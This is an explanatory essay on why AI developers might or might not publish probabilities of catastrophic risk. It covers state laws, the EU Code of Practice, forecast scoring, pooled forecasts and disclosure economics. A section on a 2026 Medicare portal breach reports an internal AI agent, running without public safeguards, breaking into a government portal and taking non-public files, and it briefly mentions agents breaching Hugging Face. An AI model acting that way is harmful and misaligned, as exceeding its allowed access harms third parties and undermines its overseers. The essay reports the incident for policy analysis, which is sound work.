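# Why AI developers would, or would not, publish forecasts of catastrophic risk

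## What a developer's risk forecast is, and what only the developer knows

AI developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They worry most about harms that involve mass deaths or very large damage, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with a model's help or a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. A risk forecast is a stated probability that a defined event of this sort will happen by a given date. Anyone can make one, and academics and professional forecasters have. But a developer has seen test results and plans that outsiders have not, and it stands to gain or lose from the number it announces.

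Two American states have defined catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds. California did so in SB 53, enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law from an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. (A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.) The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

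The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition. The original act concerned "critical harm" to 100 or more people, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Neither state's definition contains a probability, so "foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

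### Forecasts, ratings and tripwires

A risk forecast is easily confused with a capability forecast, which gives a date or probability for a model reaching a defined ability or risk tier, whether or not harm follows. (The EU's Code of Practice requires capability forecasts, for tiers that each developer defines in its own safety framework.) The Forecasting Research Institute collected both kinds for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of them thought that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. As a risk forecast, the median expert gave a 0.3% annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused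 epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI matched that team of virologists.

The capability forecast turned out to be wrong by five years or more. The risk forecast is still open, and o3's test score does not refute it. But an expert who stands by both answers should now put the risk nearer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

A safety rating puts a model's risk in a category, such as "low", and is vaguer than either kind of forecast. Unless the developer attaches a number, one reader may take "low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million, and nothing that happens afterwards can show which of them misread it. A tripwire is a threshold that commits someone to act, such as by stopping training once a model passes a certain biology test. It involves an estimate of risk only if its designers make such an estimate the trigger.

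### The five parts of a usable forecast

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) wants regulators to do that, using estimates produced by AI systems inside the companies. His proposal needs forecasts as precise as the contracts on a prediction market, where strangers must agree on who won. He lists five things that each forecast must specify and fills them in for a hypothetical future model, GPT-7. The right-hand column below adds what remains unclear when a forecaster omits each one.

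| Part | Example | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI releases GPT-7 with general API access (any customer's software can call it) before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Whether the forecast was about the release that took place |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | Whether a small outbreak counts |
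| Date | By 1 June 2029 | When, if ever, the forecaster was wrong |
| Scope | Anywhere in the world; human deaths only | Whether deaths abroad count, or dead livestock |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 is a but-for cause (no access, no incident) or a substantial contributing factor | Whether an epidemic that had nothing to do with GPT-7 counts |

The probability in a forecast can depend heavily on how much harm counts as catastrophic. Abaluck's example sets the threshold at a million deaths, the Forecasting Research Institute's question at 100,000, and the two state laws at 50 deaths or serious injuries. A developer could honestly give a tiny probability for the first and a much larger one for the last, so a headline figure is close to meaningless without its threshold.

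Even this template is imprecise. A release in January 2028 would allow seventeen months of exposure before the deadline, and a release on the last permitted day only twelve, yet both satisfy the condition. "But-for cause" and "substantial contributing factor" are also different tests, and investigators might struggle to apply either after a real epidemic. The institute's question avoids this problem by asking about all human-caused epidemics, whether or not AI contributed. But AI's share then has to be calculated by subtraction, 1.5% minus 0.3%, which is valid only if a world in which AI matches top virologists is otherwise like a world in which it does not.

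A conditional forecast gives a probability that holds only if someone takes a stated action, as in the GPT-7 example. If OpenAI never releases the model, or releases it with the safeguards, the forecast is void and nobody scores it. Conditional forecasts are most useful in pairs. In the same survey, the median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. The figure fell to 0.4% with two protections in place: measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The difference estimates how much the two protections together would reduce the risk, although a developer controls only the first.

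A conditional forecast can mislead when the forecaster also controls the condition. A developer might skip the safeguards only when its tests had shown the model to be harmless. The probability of disaster given a release without safeguards would then be low, but that wouldn't mean safeguards do little. Abaluck concedes something similar. He writes that a decision-maker really wants to know how the probability would change under each possible intervention, and that conditional forecasts can show that some action is needed without showing which.

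### Scoring a forecaster

Suppose an outsider and a developer each forecast the answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions about how an unreleased model will do on various tests, and ten of the answers turn out to be yes. The outsider gives every question a 10% chance of a yes. The developer, who has seen early results, gives 50% to twenty questions and 0% to the other eighty, and all ten yeses fall among the twenty. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A tenth of the outsider's 10% forecasts came true, as did half of the developer's 50% forecasts. But the developer's forecasts are more useful because they correctly rule out a yes on eighty of the questions.

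The difference shows in their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The outsider's average score is (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.09, and the developer's is (20 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.05.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster with no other interest does best by reporting what it believes. Let *q* be the forecaster's belief and *p* its report. The score it expects is

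*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when the report equals the belief. A developer that believes the probability is 50% but reports 10% expects a score of 0.41, compared with 0.25 if it reported 50%. The difference of 0.16 is the square of the 0.4 gap between belief and report.

Shading is reporting a probability above or below one's belief because the report has consequences. The same formula barely penalizes it when probabilities are small, as they are for catastrophes. A developer that believes 1.5% and reports 0.3% worsens its expected score by only 0.012², about 0.00014. Unless a lot of money depends on the score, almost any commercial reason to sound reassuring would outweigh that penalty. The catastrophe question will also hopefully never resolve as yes. Abaluck therefore applies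 his template to validation questions as well, which resolve soon and often enough to test a forecaster. His examples include model release dates, benchmark results and security incidents short of disaster.

### What the developer knows

A developer's private information is what it knows and outsiders do not. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers could report to governments, to one another and to independent experts, including test results, training plans, safeguards and near misses. A developer's internal use of its own models, which California's law covers, also belongs on the list.

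Of the things only the developer knows, test results are the one whose effect on outsiders' forecasts has been measured to some extent. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with the internet alone and some with AI models from mid-2025 as well. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. After learning this, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also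 said how they would update if a later trial had worse results. Their median estimate would be 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

The observed shift was small, and the larger ones are only what people say they would do. But *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a Centre for the Governance of AI report that converts capability tests into risk estimates, estimates a jump of similar proportions using a different method. In its model, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist rises from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI lets an extra ten in every hundred science and engineering undergraduates synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza, and if a study of real-world attack planning also finds a significant effect. A developer that has run tests like these on an unreleased model knows which of these probabilities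 to use, while an outsider has to average over them.

Training plans mostly affect timing. An outsider who learned that a developer was about to start a much larger training run, or had found a cheaper way to train, would expect dangerous abilities sooner and would raise any estimate of the risk before a near deadline. News of a cancelled run would lower that estimate. Plans can also change the unconditional probability without changing the conditional one. If OpenAI knew that GPT-7 could not be ready before June 2028, the condition in Abaluck's example would fail, regardless of what the model might have done. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give these details only to governments, because rivals could use them.

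Developers run models inside the company before anyone else has access, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and a model can cause harm there too. An outsider who watches only public releases will miss this internal use. A risk estimate should be higher if thousands of copies are already working with little supervision than if the model has stayed in a sealed test environment. A forecast conditional on public release, like the GPT-7 example, leaves out disasters caused by internal use.

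The state of a model's safeguards can matter as much as its abilities. Someone unsure whether a developer's safeguards work might put the risk halfway between the experts' 1.25% and 0.4%. Evidence that the safeguards held up against determined attackers would justify moving towards the lower figure, and a jailbreak that the developer knew about but had not fixed would justify moving back up. Kolt and colleagues ask developers to report cases where their procedures failed or staff never adopted them, which a published description of a safeguard is likely to omit.

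Near misses are harder to interpret. When a model tries something dangerous and fails, the attempt shows that the hazard is real, which raises the estimate of risk. But if a safeguard stopped the model, the failure also shows that the safeguard works. The first near miss of a new kind should usually raise the estimate overall, because outsiders may not have thought the event possible. An absence of reported near misses lowers the estimate only if outsiders have reason to think that the developer looks for them and would disclose them.

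### The Medicare portal

In 2026 outsiders learned a fact of this kind weeks after OpenAI did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, where staff noticed the message a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine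 days after the email, and he announced it publicly later in September.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the company published six reports of misaligned model behaviour on 16 September, and this incident did not appear to be among them. OpenAI's reporting framework uses a slower process for cases that affect a third party, for security reasons.

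Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so the breach was far below the legal thresholds for catastrophe. It would not have greatly surprised a careful forecaster, since the public already knew that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. But it combined internal use, missing safeguards and something like a near miss. For at least four weeks, outsiders estimating how often agents get out of control were using a count that OpenAI knew was too low. For almost eight weeks before that, OpenAI may not have known about the breach either, since a developer only has private information about what it has checked.

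A developer that has such facts could use them in a forecast. The remaining questions are whether it will publish one, whether the number will be informative given what the company stands to gain or lose by it, and whether anyone can check it.

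## What developers publish now, and what the rules ask of them

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to forecast. Its AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the EU market. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duty to forecast appears in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice rather than among these four obligations. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as one way of meeting the Act's obligations.

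Signing the Code is voluntary. By February 2026 it had 29 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter briefing on EU regulation. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, and the European Commission has told companies that do not sign to expect stricter controls, according to *AI Act*, by the law firm UGGC Avocats. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, but not immunity. The Code's stated objectives include a reminder that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act, according to the unofficial copy in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission said its AI Office would begin enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

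### When the next tier will fall

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, quoted here from the Future of Life Institute's online copy, requires each signatory to write a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages systemic risk. Under Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), the framework must contain "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" beyond "the highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models". The signatory must give one such estimate for each risk for which it has defined tiers.

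The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and may draw on aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates produced with competitors. The developer must justify its estimates and state their assumptions and uncertainties. Within weeks of the Code, METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, released a sample framework into the public domain that includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers.

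Suppose a developer's best model has reached the second of four tiers for biological weapons. The developer could write that it expects a third-tier model between March and September 2027. Or it could give a 20% chance of one by the end of March, 60% by the end of September and 85% by the end of the year. Both answers comply with the rules, but only the probabilities can be scored properly. The range doesn't show whether the developer is 50% or 95% sure of it, so if a third-tier model arrived in November, that would be weak evidence that the developer had forecast badly.

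Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a developer cannot avoid giving a timeline by running out of tiers. The developer must use tiers for the four risks that the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, it may use different criteria where tiers are unsuitable, and it then does not have to give a timeline.

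Each developer writes its own tiers. They must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, but one company's third tier may still be equivalent to another's second. The developer also runs most of the tests that determine whether a model has passed a tier. Read literally, "have a model" includes a model that is used internally but not released, so an outsider may have no way to tell that the forecast has come true.

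All of this concerns capability forecasts, not the chance of harm.

### The probability of harm, in words if preferred

Measure 3.4 of the Code separately requires signatories to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, but the estimate may be qualitative. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a grid that combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A developer can therefore meet the requirement to estimate probability by writing "unlikely". The measure also sets no time period, so even a percentage could leave readers unsure whether it covers one year or the model's whole life.

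These estimates go into a Model Report, which the developer writes before putting a model on the market. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. This is close to the paired conditional forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. If the developer gave both risks as numbers, officials would learn how much it thinks its safeguards reduce the risk. They would learn much less from a change from "high" to "moderate".

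The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. These conditions resemble tripwires, because Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if one of them occurs.

When a developer judges whether a risk is acceptable, the Code also requires it to leave a safety margin for the limits of its assessments. One example the Code gives of such a limit is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". On a natural reading, a developer that had underestimated its last three models should leave a wider margin for the fourth. The Code does not specify how much wider, or who should track past accuracy.

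### Who sees the estimates

The AI Office gets the whole framework, unredacted, within five business days of the developer confirming it. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may also remove sensitive commercial information. The expected date of a company's next jump in capability is highly sensitive commercial information, so a developer can easily justify removing it. The published summary of a Model Report must at least describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but no equivalent rule covers the expected dates of capability jumps.

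Officials must also follow confidentiality rules. The Code's opening recitals add that the AI Office will understand information about future developments as subject to change. This is reasonable because plans change, but it also lets a developer excuse a date it never believed.

Still, the AI Office is far better placed than other outsiders. Model Reports include test results with random samples of the model's outputs, how the company uses the model internally, the limits of its safeguards, and its development plans for the next six months. A developer may have to update its report after a near miss. These reports cover most of the private information that makes a developer's forecast worth having, so the AI Office could make its own risk forecasts. It could also check developers' timelines, because each revision of a framework comes with a version number, a date and an explanation of what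 changed. An official could compare a company's successive estimates with what its later Model Reports disclosed.

It is unclear whether anyone at the AI Office has time to do so. When the Code came out, the experts who had chaired the drafting of its safety chapter complained that nobody at the Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI development and considering what it meant for the Office's work. They asked for a foresight unit, and for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

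It also matters who inside the company writes the estimate. The head of a research division has a schedule to keep and may need the next model to look safe. The Code's standard arrangement assigns risk assessment to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Developers must also promote a healthy risk culture, and the Code's examples include giving staff the incentives and independence to assess risk without bias. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets these provisions in detail and supplies a checklist for dividing the responsibilities. These provisions should help somewhat, although the executive still works for a company that gains or loses depending on the estimate.

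### The Taskforce's pooled forecasts

In February 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help companies apply the Code consistently. On 27 March the Forecasting Research Institute presented the Taskforce with an idea for an exercise in which signatories would answer forecasting questions twice a year and the organisers would pool and anonymise the answers. The signatories asked about the frequency and how the exercise would relate to compliance.

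The Code's text partly answers both questions. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months while their models are on the market, and must usually update the Model Reports of their most capable models every six months. A twice-yearly exercise would match the schedule for the reports, but the timeline estimates belong in the frameworks, which can be reassessed half as often. Measure 1.1 allows an estimate to "take into account" aggregate forecasts made with other companies. A developer can therefore use a pooled figure as an input, but taking part does not obviously replace making its own estimate, which must still cover when that developer will have a model beyond its own highest tier.

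A pooled figure could even make the individual estimates worse. A developer that privately expected to pass a tier within months could cite a much later industry median to support a distant date in its own estimate. It would still have to state its assumptions, but it could truthfully report that most of its competitors expected a later date.

The exercise had made no visible progress by the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, an account by the civil-society project CADE, covers monitoring models after release, copyright and "marginal-risk" clauses, and reports no decision on forecasting. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* says the AI Office published its own report of the meeting on 3 August.

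Two of the July topics bear on forecasts. The first, monitoring, concerned Measure 3.5, which also obliges signatories to use their best efforts to gather information for their timeline estimates. The other was marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer relax its precautions because a competitor has already released something unsafe. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Any developer that invokes one relies on two forecasts, even if unwritten, of how likely harm is if it follows its competitor and if it does not.

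Competition law gives developers a reason to prefer pooling their forecasts through a neutral organiser to exchanging them openly. A date for passing the next tier also hints at a future product, and competitors who tell one another such dates invite suspicion of collusion. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* reports a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. If the organiser collected the forecasts and returned only a summary, each company would learn less about its rivals' plans.

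### What the pool hides

Suppose five developers each state the probability that they will have a model beyond their next biological tier within six months. One has a promising training run under way and answers 30%. The other four answer 2%. The mean is (30 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 7.6%, and the median, the middle answer, is 2%. The median would still be 2% whether the first developer answered 2% or 99%.

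A government would probably care most about the chance that at least one of the five passes its tier. If their chances are independent, this is

1 − 0.70 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 35%.

They may well not be independent, since developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff. But the answer must be between 30%, the largest single probability, and 38%, the sum of all five. The table compares this case with two others.

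| The five answers | Mean | Median | Chance that at least one passes its tier, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 7.6% | 2% | 35% |
| 7.6% from all five | 7.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
| 2% from all five | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The mean is much more useful than the median for this purpose. Readers can multiply the mean by the number of developers to get the ceiling of 38%, without knowing who gave the high answer. If they had only the median, they couldn't tell the first row from the last, or a chance of about one in three from one in ten.

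The mean does worse when all five developers answer the same question about the world, such as whether a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people next year. The outlier's 30% then conflicts with the others' 2%, and at least one of those answers is badly off. The outlier may have seen alarming test results that the others lack, which would put the best estimate near 30%, or it may have made a mistake, which would put the best estimate near 2%. Someone who thought these two explanations equally likely would settle on 16%. The mean gives the outlier a fifth of the weight in either case, and the median gives it none. Averaging the logarithms of the odds produces 3.6%. No formula can determine the right weight from the five numbers alone, because it depends on what the outlier knows, and anonymity makes it impossible to ask.

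The organisers could publish all five answers without names, so that readers would at least see the 30%. This would be the better choice if the names stayed secret, but in such a small group people might work out who gave each answer. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk obligations, and these companies follow one another's hiring and computer purchases closely.

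Even the mean reveals information about individual forecasts, because any participant can subtract its own answer from the total. The developer at 30% learns that the others average 2%. Each developer at 2% learns that its four competitors average 9%, and it may have a good idea which of them gave a high forecast. If the mean had been 2% six months earlier, the rise to 7.6% would mean that the forecasts had increased by a combined 28 percentage points, which a competitor could easily connect to one company's new training run.

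Pooling also prevents outsiders from tracking each company's accuracy. Suppose the epidemic in the shared question occurs. The developer that answered 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, the others get 0.96, and the pooled 7.6% gets 0.85. The public can see that the group did badly, but not that one member did much better than the rest. If no epidemic occurs, the outlier scores 0.09 and the others 0.0004, and the public can't see that difference either. Over many questions, such differences would show whose warnings deserve attention. The organiser could keep individual scores privately, but the public would then have to rely on the organiser to use them.

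The arithmetic also requires the developers to answer comparable questions, but the tier question differs between them because each defines its own tiers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare between companies because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. One developer's 30% might refer to helping a novice grow a common bacterium, and another's 2% to helping an expert improve a virus. The average of the two would not be an estimate of either. The organisers could avoid this by writing common questions with a common test, but the answers would no longer be the estimates that Measure 1.1 requires.

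### American disclosure laws

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, including how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't prescribe a format for the results, so a probability is optional here as well. It covers the risks of models that developers already have, and doesn't require them to estimate when they will reach their next threshold.

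Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public does not receive this summary, so independent forecasters do not benefit from it directly.

SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception matters a great deal for forecasts, because an honest forecast can still look foolish later. If a developer published a risk estimate of 0.3% for sound reasons and a disaster followed, it would have a defence. But it would struggle to claim good faith if it had published 0.3% because that sounded better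 than its own staff's estimate of 1.5%, and the internal estimate came to light.

The law does penalize some shading, which the Brier score hardly does at such low probabilities. The civil penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The prohibition is also easier to apply to precise statements than to vague ones. A published estimate of 0.3% can contradict an internal memo with an estimate of 1.5%, while the word "low" can be stretched to fit both. A developer that publishes no estimate beyond the required summaries gives a prosecutor no extra statement to examine, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise against publishing a number.

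New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but does not require them to make forecasts. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The laws differ most clearly in how soon developers must report incidents. New York allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days if the incident poses no imminent danger. Faster reports would give forecasters more recent data if the state shared them.

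Six companies, including all five developers surveyed below, also made voluntary promises in a White House accord signed in September 2026. They promised to set up internal controls, a team to oversee those controls, independent outside assessment and a board committee to receive the findings. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies later agreed to hire the outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027. None of these promises involves a forecast, though a board committee would be a natural recipient for one.

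The "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026 comes closer to committing developers to publish forecasts. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their frontier models and to provide early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. A company could meet the commitment to disclose risks with either a percentage or a purely verbal description.

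### What five developers have published

Most developers have chosen to describe risk with adjectives and thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares company frameworks with the EU Code, using the versions in force in November 2025. At least one company, Anthropic, has since replaced its policy, so the table below shows the frameworks as they stood then. The table also includes dates that the companies gave elsewhere.

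| Developer and framework | Signed the EU safety chapter? | Probability of catastrophe | Date for a future capability | How it expresses risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Yes | None | None in the policy; late 2026 or early 2027 for "powerful AI" in a submission to the White House | Capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards; verbal ratings in a separate risk report |
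| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Yes | None | None in the framework; a 2025 statement that upcoming models would reach "High" in biology, without a date | "High" and "Critical" capability levels |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Yes (Google) | None | None | Critical capability levels, with alerts set to go off before a model reaches them |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | No | None | None | "Moderate", "high" and "critical" risk |
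| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Yes | None | None | Maximum rates of bad behaviour on tests |

xAI's framework looks the most quantitative. Its criteria for deployment included answering fewer than one in twenty restricted requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, and lying less than half the time on a test of honesty. These are useful figures because outsiders could in principle repeat the tests. But they measure how often a model misbehaves under test conditions. Getting from there to the probability of a catastrophe would require estimates of how many people will ask, how many of them could act on the answer, and how many would succeed. The framework stopped before those steps.

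Anthropic came closest to publishing a risk forecast, in a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage human oversight. The company judged that a model's misaligned actions had a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. This rating addresses harm and not just capability, but it is not numerical.

Such vagueness has a practical reason. Frameworks exist mainly to settle whether a company may go ahead with a model, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares them with the Code's rules on that decision. A release committee needs to know whether a model is above or below a threshold, and its members can agree on that while privately holding very different views of the chance of disaster. But setting the threshold requires at least a rough idea of how much harm to expect on either side of it.

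Executives have given numbers more freely than their companies have in published documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really, really badly. He did not give the deadline, threshold of harm or condition that a usable forecast needs, so his estimate cannot be scored. If he later said 20%, nobody could tell whether he thought the risk had fallen or was using a narrower definition of "badly".

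The signatories' confidential frameworks should by now contain better information than what they publish, at least on timing. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that at the end of July 2026, days before enforcement was due to begin, OpenAI outlined how its practices align with the Code. Signatories may remove commercially sensitive material from what they publish, so a company that gives no date on its website has not necessarily broken the Code. The AI Office may already have several developers' estimates of when they will pass their next biological or cyber tier, but the public cannot learn what those estimates are or whether earlier ones came true.

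## Why a company would keep its forecast to itself

None of the five developers in the table has published a probability of catastrophe. Their silence is slightly surprising given economic theory. The safest developer should gain by announcing its risk, which would make the silent ones look worse, so the next safest should then announce its own. But the theory depends on conditions that developers' forecasts mostly don't meet.

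### Why silence should not last

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can leave the box unlabelled or state a minimum, but cannot lie. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying seven. By the same logic, the buyer should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, so the seller does best to state the true number. Hotz and Xiao note that Paul Milgrom independently reached this result, which economists call unravelling, in the same year.

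Suppose that many developers each know the chance that their unreleased model will cause a catastrophe, and that these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 10%. (The figures are invented, and large to keep the arithmetic simple.) Each developer wants outsiders to believe that its risk is low. If all of them stay silent, outsiders can only assume that each one's risk is the average, 5%. A developer at 1% then looks five times as risky as it is, so it publishes its figure, and so does every other developer below 5%.

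The developers still silent have forecasts between 5% and 10%, so outsiders assume each one's risk is 7.5%. Those between 5% and 7.5% then publish too. The assumed risk of the rest rises to 8.75%, then to about 9.4%, and so on until only a developer at 10% has nothing to gain by publishing. Outsiders who understand this argument can treat any silent developer as a 10% risk from the start.

The argument holds even if a developer has no competitors. Grossman was mainly interested in a monopolist selling a product that buyers have never tried. If a lone developer announced that its risk was "below 5%", readers should assume the risk is 5%, because a developer whose risk was 3% would have said "below 3%".

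But Grossman assumed that buyers can check the seller's statement afterwards at no cost, as they can by counting the fruit in a box. He contrasted this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no patient can verify. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that the result depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. A forecast of 0.3% is more like the doctor's claim, because a developer that believed 10% could also announce 0.3%, and outsiders might never be able to show that it had lied. Unravelling should work better for test results, which an independent evaluator can try to reproduce.

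Grossman's remedy for unverifiable quality is a warranty. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a factory built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, and a seller of good cars can afford to promise compensation if it does. A developer can't credibly make this promise about a catastrophe, because paying $1 million for each of a million deaths would cost $1 trillion.

Unravelling also requires an audience that rewards low risk. Buyers pay less for a box with fewer apples because they will eat the apples themselves. A firm choosing a coding assistant would bear only a tiny share of the harm from any global catastrophe its supplier might cause, so it has little reason to pay more for a safer supplier. Regulators, staff and some investors may care more, but other investors may like a high risk forecast, because a model that could help start an epidemic is presumably also good at profitable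 biology. If some developers want to look dangerous and others want to look safe, outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding a high forecast or a low one.

### What a cost of disclosure does

Even if outsiders could verify every forecast, a modest cost of publishing would stop the unravelling. Robert Verrecchia showed this in 1983 with a model of a manager who knows something about a firm's value and releases it only if the news is better than some threshold. As Richardson (2001) summarises the main result in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the higher the cost of disclosure, the better the news has to be before the manager releases it.

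Suppose that publishing costs a developer as much as 2 extra percentage points of believed risk, meaning the risk that outsiders attribute to it. Let *t* be the risk at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it publishes, it bears *t* + 2. If it stays silent, outsiders assume the average risk of all silent developers, who range from *t* to 10%. So

*t* + 2 = (*t* + 10) / 2, which gives *t* = 6.

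Developers whose risk is below 6% publish their forecasts, and the rest stay silent. Outsiders correctly assume that silent developers have an average risk of 8%. A developer at 7% would like to show that its risk is lower than that, but publishing carries a penalty equivalent to 2 points of risk, which would leave it as badly off as if outsiders put its risk at 9%. If the penalty is *c* points, developers publish when their risk is below 10 − 2*c* percent.

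| Cost of publishing, in points of believed risk | Who publishes | Average of the published forecasts | Average risk of the silent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | 5% | – |
| 1 | Those below 8% | 4% | 9% |
| 2 | Those below 6% | 3% | 8% |
| 3 | Those below 4% | 2% | 7% |
| 5 | Nobody | – | 5% |

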